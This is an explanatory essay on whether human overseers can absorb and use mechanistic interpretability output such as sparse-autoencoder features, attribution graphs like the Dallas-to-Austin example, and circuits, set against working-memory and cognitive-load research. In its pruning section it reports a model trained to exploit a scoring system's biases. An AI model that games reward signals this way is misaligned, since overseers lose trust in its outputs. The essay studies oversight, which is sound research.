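# How much mechanistic detail a human overseer can absorb and use

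## What is an overseer shown, and what counts as using it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. The field exists because developers do not design those parts directly. They design a training process, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. Developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

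An overseer is a person who must judge whether an AI model is safe or correct and who can act on that judgment, such as an engineer who decides whether to release a model or an auditor who searches it for hidden behaviour. Much of the research aims to let overseers monitor a model for signs of danger, change its mechanisms, or predict what it will do in new situations. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "or to accomplish other practical goals". The "or" matters because people who can predict a network's behaviour in this way often cannot accomplish the other goals.

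Researchers offer the overseer three main things to look at: lists of features, circuits, and attribution graphs.

### Features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. Attention heads update these numbers by carrying information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of simple units called neurons, update them by transforming the information at a single token.

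Reading the model neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that the pattern must affect the behaviour that goes with the concept, as well as predict the concept's presence.

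The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half, the decoder $D$, tries to rebuild $h$ from the few entries that remain. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

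The first term grows when the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second grows with the total activity in $z$, so minimizing it pushes most entries to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of $z$ is an unnamed candidate feature. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and labels it. The overseer receives a list of labelled concepts, with a number for how active each one was on a given text.

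Such a list can be unstable and incomplete. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. A feature can also miss cases that its label seems to cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a narrower "short" feature activates instead. So an overseer can't conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone just because the list has no feature labelled "deception".

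A sparse autoencoder describes activity at one point in the model but not how the model gets from there to the next point. A transcoder addresses this by learning to produce an MLP's output from its input, again through a small number of active features, so that it can replace the MLP. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They replaced all the MLPs with it and called the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts.

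That leaves a sizeable gap, which the researchers close separately for each prompt. They copy over the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output is inaccurate. The patched version then reproduces the original's outputs exactly on that prompt. It may compute them differently, as Ameisen and colleagues stress, and nobody can interpret the error terms.

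### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of a model's internal parts and connections that together carry out one behaviour. To find one, researchers replace a part's activity with its activity on a different input and measure how much the output changes. They keep the parts and connections that substantially affect the output.

The standard example is a model that reads the sequence A B C A B and tends to continue with C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. A second head, active at the final B, attends to the position with that information and raises the probability of C. Most people could follow this explanation and apply it to a new sequence. Larger models spread the same behaviour over more components. Barez and colleagues estimate that a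 circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

An attribution graph is narrower in scope and much finer in grain. It is a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

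where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. With the attention patterns held fixed, the arrows into a feature simply add up to its total input. A reader can therefore see how much of the "Texas" activity came from "Dallas" and how much from elsewhere. The price of holding attention fixed is that the graph contains no account of why the model moved information from one token to another.

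Software then prunes the weaker nodes and arrows, but what remains is still too much to take in at once. So researchers merge features with similar meanings and roles into supernodes, each drawn as a single box. In one *Circuit Tracing* example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The prompt calls for an acronym, so only the word's initial D matters, and the researchers merge the three features into one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range they needed. They group features by hand, so the boxes an overseer sees partly reflect their judgment about what matters.

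### The Dallas prompt

The best-known attribution graph comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, and it answered "Austin". The model could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

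The raw material was a set of active features without names. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one and labelled them. Some respond to the word "capital". Others raise the probability that the next word will be the name of some capital, and a further group raises the probability of "Austin" in particular. Grouping these gave the supernodes "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", alongside "Dallas" and "Texas". (Anyone who wants to check this work needs patience: in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a researcher describes annotating the activations behind the Dallas example by hand over several days.)

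The arrows between the boxes form two main routes. "Dallas" activates "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". "Capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to the answer without passing through "Texas", so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a direct association.

All of that describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the real one by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced activity in "Texas" but barely changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", found the features for California, and substituted them for the Texas features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This last result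 is the most persuasive because the answer changed in the specific way the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, later reported the same intermediate step and the same kind of shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. They also explain that such a graph records a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general. The Dallas graph is one of the method's successes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

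### Absorbing the explanation

The simplest way to test an overseer who has studied the Dallas diagram is to ask them to recall what leads to what. A correct answer shows that they remember the diagram, but someone can recite "Dallas activates Texas" with little idea of what follows from it.

A harder test measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output after seeing an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020) distinguish two versions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of it, and then predict the output for an altered input.

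The Dallas graph shows why the choice between them matters. One of its boxes reads "say Austin", so a person can predict "Austin" just by reading the label, without understanding how the model gets there. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes this problem of leakage in general terms, and adds that nobody wants to read a new explanation for every input. A useful explanation should carry over to cases it was not written for, so it is better to ask the person to predict what the model will answer when Dallas is replaced with Oakland.

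Even that question has a flaw, because anyone who knows American geography would guess "Sacramento" without a graph. The test needs a comparison group or a first round without the explanation. Barez and colleagues write the quantity of interest as a difference:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same logic in a two-phase test of models' explanations of themselves. Explanations can improve users' predictions very little. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 responses on five explanation methods. Users gave a composite of several methods some of the best ratings, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

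Human tests are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model in place of the human reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that the model can reach the prediction without using the explanation. A high score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that a person would understand the explanation.

### Using it

An overseer uses an explanation when it helps them find a fault, make a better decision, or repair the model. Predicting what the model will do is rarely their goal in itself. Barez and colleagues define "debugging utility" as the same difference as above, but with "error fixed" in place of "correct prediction".

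Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it could improve performance on a specified decision task, and they separate this from the improvement people actually achieve. In an invented example, overseers must decide whether each of 100 models is safe to release. They get 70 right without explanations and 72 with them. An ideal reader, who extracts everything relevant from the explanations, would get 90. The explanations therefore make 20 more correct decisions possible, but the overseers gain only 2 because they fail to extract the information or act on it. If the ideal reader also got 70, the explanations would contain nothing that helps with this decision, and better training or better diagrams would not help.

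Someone can predict a model well and still gain little. Part of the reason is logical, since predicting an output requires knowledge of the model, but recognising it as wrong also requires knowledge of the world. A person who simulated a model perfectly would predict its mistakes too, and could accept every one of them. For example, the Dallas graph would look much the same to a reader who didn't know the capital of Texas.

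An explanation can also affect what people notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were identical in every condition. People who saw a formula with two inputs were the best at predicting the model's output, but they made no better use of its advice on ordinary apartments. On apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the mistake. This disadvantage essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments. The note didn't explain the model's workings, which suggests that the formula had drawn people's attention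 away from the apartment itself. These were laypeople with a linear formula, so the size of the effect may not carry over to specialists with attribution graphs, though the mechanism seems likely to.

A prediction test can hide this problem because it instructs people to study the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, which compared a prediction task with real decisions. One group predicted whether a simulated AI would judge a plate of food to be above a certain share of fat. Another group made that judgment themselves with the AI's advice. Both groups saw two styles of explanation, one showing similar plates as examples and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised. The prediction group preferred and trusted the examples, while the decision group preferred and trusted the ingredient lists,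 even though they caught the AI's errors more often with the examples.

An overseer can absorb every detail of a mechanistic explanation and still be unable to find a fault in the model, because the fault may lie in something the explanation omits, such as the error terms, the attention patterns, or the model's behaviour on other prompts.

### Confidence

The food experiment also shows why an overseer's own sense of having understood cannot replace either test. The relevant property is calibration, the match between a person's confidence and how often the person is right. Researchers measure it by recording a confidence rating with each judgment and comparing the ratings with the results. An overseer who reports 90% confidence in each of fifty verdicts and gets thirty right is overconfident by thirty percentage points.

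Questions about confidence need to specify what the confidence is in. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people separately how confident they were in their guess about the model's output, in the model's prediction, and in their own final estimate. The answers can differ, since someone may be sure of what a model will predict but doubt that the prediction is correct.

Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their own performance tended to do worse. They also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when truthful ones revealed the bias. An explanation that raises an overseer's confidence without improving accuracy can make decisions worse, because someone who feels sure has less reason to run another test or ask a colleague before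 approving the model.

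## How many interacting parts can a person hold in mind?

A reader has to combine several boxes and arrows from the attribution graph to predict what the model will answer when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas". People do this in working memory, the small store where they hold and combine information during a task. Psychologists have measured its limits by counting how many items from a list people can repeat back and how many variables they can relate. Understanding a circuit is more like relating variables, but the research on lists shows why counting the boxes in a diagram can mislead.

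### Items and chunks

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and then repeated it. They could repeat about seven items, and the kind of item mattered surprisingly little. In one experiment, people could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words, even though a word chosen from a thousand carries ten times as much information as a binary digit. If memory held a fixed amount of information, someone who can repeat seven decimal digits could repeat only two or three such words. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit.

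Miller describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith that shows how much learning a chunk requires. Twenty people could repeat about nine binary digits, or seven digits from 0 to 7. Smith taught them to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5, for example. After five or ten minutes of study they could repeat longer binary sequences, but the gain was smaller than the grouping should have allowed. Miller argues that people lost part of the next group while they were still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself in the same schemes and eventually repeated about 40 binary digits without error.

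Drawing three features as one supernode doesn't by itself make them a single chunk in the reader's memory. A supernode labeled "Texas" probably works as a chunk at once because the reader already has the concept. An unfamiliar grouping may take practice, much as chess players need practice before they see a position as a few familiar patterns.

Miller suspected that the number seven was a coincidence. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that the true limit averages about four chunks, and that people reach higher totals by grouping and rehearsing. To prevent this, experimenters can show a large array too briefly for rehearsal, or make people repeat an irrelevant word throughout. They also have to know what counts as a chunk for the person they are testing. Cowan's example is the string "fbicbsibmirs", which has twelve letters but only four chunks for someone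 who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

Researchers still dispute the number. Cowan lists seven rival views. One is that memory fades with time and has no fixed number of slots, and another is that different kinds of material have separate limits. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments comparing Cowan's four-unit model with a seven-unit one.

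An overseer may be able to hold fewer than four parts in mind. Cowan's figure of four is for storage alone, and he excludes tasks in which people must also store the intermediate results of their thinking. In one such task, people compare each item in a stream with the item *n* places earlier, which is difficult even when *n* is three. Reasoning about a mechanism also requires storing intermediate results.

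People also tend to forget how items are connected before they forget the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on randomly selected words from lists of different lengths. Longer lists produced more errors, but people mostly confused the correct word with another from the same list, and very rarely chose a word that had not been on it, which suggests they remembered the words but forgot which went where. If this carries over to diagrams, a reader of the Dallas graph will remember that it contains "Texas" and "say a capital" but may confuse which arrows go into which box. That would be a serious loss, because the arrows are what the graph adds to a list of features.

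### Interacting variables

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring capacity by the complexity of the relations people can process. "Tom is taller than Peter" relates two people. Putting Bob, Tom and Peter in order of height relates three, and is harder than understanding either of the two comparisons it combines. Halford, Wilson and Phillips later put the human limit at one relation among four things at a time, in *Relational knowledge*.

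The best-known test of this limit uses statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that freshness matters more to them for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. If $y$ is how much they like a cake, the size of this interaction is

$$(y_{\text{fresh, carrot}} - y_{\text{frozen, carrot}}) - (y_{\text{fresh, chocolate}} - y_{\text{frozen, chocolate}})$$

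With icing as a third variable, the three-way interaction is the value of this expression for iced cakes minus its value for plain ones. A fourth variable, such as richness, adds another subtraction of the same kind. If each variable has two values, a graph of an *n*-way interaction has $2^n$ bars, or sixteen for a four-way interaction.

Interactions are a good test of how many parts a person can hold in mind because people can't ignore one of the variables without risking a wrong conclusion. Suppose icing strengthens the preference for fresh carrot cake and leaving it off reverses that preference. Someone who ignores the icing sees only the average of the two cases and may conclude that there is no preference.

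Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave people graphs of interactions among two to five variables. According to a press account, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), the participants were 30 academics who were used to interpreting this type of data. The variables were fictitious so nobody could rely on familiar chunks. Each problem paired the graphs with a verbal description that participants had to complete. The researchers timed them and asked after each problem how confident they were.

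*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) reports that participants' accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too, so they had some sense that they were struggling.

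In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave a version of the task to 86 students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. Each problem had four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The key comparison is between two three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Both have sixteen bars and a similar amount of text, so the main difference is how many variables the student must consider together.

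| Problem | Bars | Students with both problems right | Correct answers overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 75 of 86 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 65 of 86 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 63 of 86 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 50 of 86 | 72% | 65 seconds |

Doubling the number of bars from eight to sixteen while keeping the interactions three-way made the students slower but no less accurate. Adding a fourth interacting variable, with the number of bars fixed, lowered their accuracy by twelve percentage points. Four is therefore better understood as the point where errors become common than as a hard limit. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so the only evidence here for a collapse in accuracy at five comes from the 30 academics.

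A separate experiment by Du and Sun shows that people can also find four elements easy to handle. They gave 220 students statements such as B < G and G > K and asked them to order the letters without taking notes. The average score was 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. Scores this close to the maximum can hide differences in difficulty, but the contrast with the cake problems is still large. A student can place one letter at a time and then rehearse the sequence, whereas the interaction problems have no such partial answer.

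An attribution graph is like the letters in one respect, because the arrows into a feature add up and a reader can take them one by one, keeping a running total. But the inputs also interact, because a feature stays inactive until its total input reaches a threshold. For example, a feature with a threshold of 5 might have three inputs that contribute 3, 2 and 2. Removing either of the smaller inputs leaves a total of 5, and the feature stays active. Removing both leaves 3, and the feature switches off, so a reader who considers the smaller inputs separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

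Halford warned in the University of Queensland's account that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision as a result. An overseer who drops a variable from a graph without noticing may be quite confident in the result, and so may not ask for help as they could if they had given up on the graph.

### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load theory applies these limits to the design of teaching materials. The educational psychologist John Sweller set it out in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), where he tried to explain why students can solve problems yet learn little from them. A novice typically compares the current state of a problem with the goal, looks for a step that reduces the difference, and keeps track of subgoals. This uses so much working memory that little is left for noticing the problem's general structure. An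 overseer who searches a graph for the cause of one suspicious output may likewise find the cause without learning much about the model.

Cognitive load theory divides the demand a task places on working memory into two main types. Intrinsic load depends on the material and what the learner already knows, while extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. For example, if a graph's labels are in a separate table, the reader has to remember a feature's number while looking up its name, which teaches them nothing about the model. The choice between bars and lines can also matter. *Gestalt laws of perceptual organisation and graph comprehension* (2012) builds on earlier findings that people interpret the same two-variable data differently in the two formats.

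Intrinsic load depends on element interactivity, the number of parts a person must consider together to understand the material. A list of foreign words has low interactivity because a student can learn each word separately, so a long list takes time to learn but isn't hard to understand. An equation has high interactivity because moving one symbol requires changes to the others.

Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas restated the theory in 2019, in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design: 20 Years Later*. Its central condition is that the two types of load together must fit within a person's capacity $C$:

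$$L_{\text{intrinsic}} + L_{\text{extraneous}} \leq C$$

Earlier versions added a third type, germane load, for effort that helps learning. The 2019 restatement treats germane processing as working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic load rather than the extraneous load, and no longer counts it as an extra demand.

A better layout can therefore reduce only the extraneous load. A designer can move the labels next to the boxes, but if four inputs jointly determine whether a feature is active, the reader still has to consider all four together. Reducing the intrinsic load requires asking an easier question, dividing the question into steps, or relying on chunks the reader already has.

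### Counting the Dallas graph

The simplified Dallas graph has five supernodes, counting "say Austin" and the answer as one. Five arrows connect them, and three lead into "say Austin", from "Texas", "say a capital" and "Dallas".

Suppose, for illustration, that each box contains three features, as the "digital" box in *Circuit Tracing* does, though the true number varies. The five boxes then become fifteen features. Each arrow between two boxes can stand for up to nine arrows between features, which makes up to 45 in all. There may also be arrows between features in the same box.

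How many of these a reader needs depends on the question:

| Question | Boxes involved | Features involved | Can the reader take them in turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "Dallas" activate "Texas"? | 2 | 6 | Yes, one arrow at a time |
| Does "Dallas" influence "say Austin" through "Texas"? | 3 | 9 | Yes, but the reader must then join the two links |
| Does "say Austin" stay active without "Texas"? | 4 | 12 | No, the three inputs decide it together |
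| Does "say Austin" stay active without "Dallas" and "capital"? | 5 | 15 | Partly, by working out "Texas" and "say a capital" first |

The question about removing "Texas" involves only four boxes, but it is at the limit that Halford and colleagues propose. The reader has to relate "say Austin" to all three of its inputs, because the effect of losing one depends on what the other two supply. The suppression experiments are consistent with this dependence. When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model produced words that were not capitals, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. "Texas" promotes "Austin" in particular only in combination with "say a capital".

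The last question involves more boxes but may be easier to manage. A reader can first work out that suppressing "Dallas" reduces "Texas", then that suppressing "capital" reduces "say a capital", and finally consider what is left to activate "say Austin". Influence in an attribution graph runs only from the prompt to the answer, so a reader can often divide a question into steps like these, except where many arrows meet at one box.

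Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" also involves every box, but it is easier than one would expect from the number of boxes. "Texas" becomes "California" and "say Austin" becomes "say Sacramento", while "capital" and "say a capital" stay the same. The reader can update the boxes one by one, as long as they keep track of which have changed.

When features are shown separately, even the question about "Texas" exceeds anyone's working memory. Nine features feed the three that make up "say Austin", so a reader who considers just one of those three must relate ten features. Supernodes tidy the page and also make the question small enough to hold in mind.

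Supernodes make some relations inaccessible, as Halford and colleagues find for chunking in general. Suppose that only one of the three "Texas" features promotes "say Austin" and the other two promote words such as "Houston". The supernode diagram would still have a single arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin". A reader couldn't tell from it that suppressing one feature would be enough to remove the answer, or that the other two were irrelevant to it. An overseer who wants to repair the model would need this detail.

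### Can anyone measure load?

Load must not exceed capacity, but neither has an agreed unit, so researchers can't check this condition by comparing two numbers. If they infer a high load from poor performance and then use the high load to explain the poor performance, their reasoning is circular. To avoid this, they need a measure of load that doesn't depend on performance.

Load is often measured by questionnaire, and Du and Sun asked the students to rate theirs after the cake problems. About half of the students had begun the session by completing distant analogies, such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to what?", while the rest had only judged finished ones. Those who completed analogies reported a slightly lower total load (30.8 against 33.2), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also solved the four-way problems about ten seconds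 faster, but were not measurably more accurate.

So the ratings were in line with speed but were little use for judging accuracy, which matters more to an overseer. The students gave their ratings after finishing the problems, so someone who had struggled might report a high load because of the struggle. Du and Sun's total also includes germane load, which the 2019 restatement no longer treats as an added demand, so two researchers who accept the theory could calculate different totals from the same answers.

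Another method is to give people a second task, such as pressing a button whenever they hear a tone, and treat slow reactions as a sign that the main task is using up capacity. This avoids asking people how they feel. But it assumes that listening for tones and reading a diagram draw on the same capacity, and one of the rival views Cowan lists is that they don't.

The theory is also flexible enough to explain many different results after the fact. *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency* (2026) reports a simulated-driving experiment with a display projected into the driver's view. On one gaze measure, differences between drivers with larger and smaller working memories appeared, disappeared and reappeared as the conditions changed. The paper attributes this pattern to the combination of the traffic's element interactivity and the drivers' control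 of their attention. This may be correct, but an explanation with two adjustable causes could also have fit many other patterns.

The number of elements a person has to hold in mind depends on what they already know. The puzzle "Four days after the day before yesterday is Friday. What day is it today?" has the same structure as $x - 2 + 4 = 7$. (The answers are Wednesday and 5.) Most adults find the equation much easier because they can turn $-2 + 4$ into $+2$ without thinking, but they have no such habit for weekdays. Similarly, someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can treat those two boxes and the arrow between them as a single fact, while a reader who knows no American geography has to hold all three in mind.

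The theory would be impossible to refute if researchers could decide what counted as an element after seeing the results. They can avoid this by fixing the count in advance and checking the chunks separately. Cowan suggests checking the chunks by timing people as they recall a list, because people pause between chunks and recall the items within each chunk quickly. He adds that few researchers have measured chunks directly.

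These criticisms mostly don't apply to the experiments on interacting variables. The experimenters set the number of variables beforehand, made familiar chunks hard to use, and measured accuracy, so the results don't depend on ratings of load. When designing explanations, it seems safer to count the things people must relate to answer a question than to estimate their total load. Even that count is only a rough guide when readers differ in what they know.

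### Detail kept on the screen

One objection is that overseers don't have to memorise an attribution graph. It stays on the screen, so they can look at any part of it again, take notes, and hide the boxes that don't matter.

The objection is right about storage. Cowan excludes experiments in which an array stays visible while people recall it, because they can look again and refill their working memory. His figure of four chunks therefore does not limit the size of diagram an overseer can work with. Notes also help. In the question about removing "Dallas" and "capital", the reader can write "Texas: weak" and "say a capital: weak" and stop thinking about how they reached those results.

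Even with a display, though, the reader still has to work out how the parts relate. Du and Sun kept the text and graphs on the screen until the students answered, so that they would not have to remember them. The students still got fewer four-way problems right than three-way ones. They could look at any of the sixteen bars whenever they liked, but many of them failed to see how all four variables fitted together.

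A pilot study is consistent with this. *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?* gave people visual pattern puzzles, with or without a sketchpad for storing partial solutions. The researchers expected memory capacity to matter less to people who had the sketchpad, but the results went against this. This suggests that people with a larger working memory have an advantage beyond the ability to store partial solutions, though one small study can't establish that notes are useless for reasoning.

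A display can also add work, because each time readers look away from a box, they have to find it again and remember why they wanted it. *Graph Mapping* is a reasoning test built from networks of nodes and connecting lines. Its designers similarly assumed that problems would be harder when people cannot identify a node from its own connections and have to work through its neighbours. Readers of attribution graphs also work through neighbouring nodes whenever they trace a route.

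Software can test how parts interact as well as display them. An overseer who wants to know whether "say Austin" stays active without "Texas" can suppress "Texas" in the model and check the result. They don't have to hold the three inputs in mind to answer that question, but somebody still has to choose which experiments to run. There are 31 ways to suppress one or more of five boxes, and 32,767 ways to suppress one or more of fifteen features. To pick a useful few, the overseer needs some idea of which parts might interact.

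## How large are the explanations, and how long do they take to read?

The simplified Dallas graph has five boxes because researchers removed or merged nearly everything else. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that answered "Austin". An overseer who spent ten seconds on each feature's label would need about 83,000 hours to read them all once, which is 52 years at 1,600 working hours a year.

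Nobody has to read the whole list, because few features are active at once. This transcoder averages 235 active features per token, so the ten or so tokens of the Dallas prompt would activate about 2,350. Those features form roughly 2.8 million pairs. Not every pair has an arrow, but Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of arrows.

### What pruning removes

To decide what to delete, pruning software estimates how much each node influences the output. It ignores whether an arrow is positive or negative, and scales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a route is the product of the arrows along it, and one node's influence on another is the sum over all routes between them. If $A$ is the table of scaled arrows, the table of influences is

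$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers routes of one arrow, $A^2$ routes of two, and so on. Suppose that "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", that "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", and that the shortcut from "Dallas" supplies another 0.1. The influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.4.

The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, but that often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

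Ameisen and colleagues measure the cost of pruning with a completeness score. It estimates how much of the input to the graph's most important nodes comes from nodes the reader can inspect, as opposed to error terms and nodes that the software has deleted. They give these figures for one prompt that calls for an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
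| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest of these graphs has more than five times as many nodes as the Dallas diagram has boxes, yet it leaves out over 40% of the input.

Completeness gives credit for partial explanations. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that reaches the output from the prompt rather than from an error term. One graph scored 0.80 on completeness but 0.61 on replacement. The replacement score is more relevant to overseers who want to trace an answer back to its cause, because a gap anywhere along the path can keep them from finding where it began.

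Neither score measures faithfulness, because both describe the replacement model rather than the original. To check how well the two models match, the researchers ran suppression tests like those on the Dallas prompt. For pairs of features, the correlation between the graph's predictions and the actual effects was 0.72. They also disturbed both models in the same way and found reasonably similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A pruned graph can therefore be nearly as complete as the full one and still be wrong about the original model's mechanism.

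Pruning by influence can also remove routes that are weak but important. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of an automated scoring system, one of which favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The route through the features for the scorer's biases was quite weak, and several unrelated routes contributed more. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues pushed the bias features in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables". Heavier pruning could have removed the route that an overseer would most want to see.

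The last reduction, from a pruned graph to a few labelled boxes, has no score. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much their hand-made diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that detect a maths problem. Such omissions are reasonable in a diagram that illustrates one mechanism, but an overseer deciding whether a model is safe has more reason to worry about them.

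### Hours per prompt

When Anthropic announced the method in March 2025, it estimated that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

Much of this effort goes into labelling. Features close to the prompt or the output are fairly easy to label because they usually correspond to particular words. Those in the middle layers are more abstract, so the reader may also have to look at the words they promote and the features they connect to. Software can draft the labels, but Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable. (*automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes automating the grouping as well, which would save some of the time.)

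People also misinterpret features. Before researchers had run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they thought one feature stood for "the sum ends in 5", when it actually stood for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Arithmetic is unusually easy to check, because running every sum shows exactly when a feature is active. The researchers expect such errors to be worse for something like refusal, where there may be dozens of similar features and no equivalent set of cases to run. Even for two-digit addition, the 18-layer test model had 2,931 prominent features.

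What a reader learns from one graph may also be of limited use for the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Several features promoted the word, each on only some of the prompts, so a reader who had labelled a "say during" feature on one prompt might have to find and label a different one on another.

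The team estimated that about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight, which further increases the time needed for each useful explanation. If each attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, a reader spends twelve hours on average to get a satisfying explanation, or somewhat less if they can recognise a hopeless graph early. The estimate is the researchers' own judgment about prompts they chose, so the share could be higher or lower for the prompts an overseer cares about.

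Two of their failures suggest it may be lower. In one, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option, because that step depended on attention. In the other, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling its letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. A transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike its training data, and people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write such text.

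### Circuits that cover a whole task

A circuit can describe how a model performs a task on many inputs, so a reader doesn't have to start again with every prompt. The classic example in a real language model is a 2022 study of OpenAI's GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They studied a task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups with different roles.

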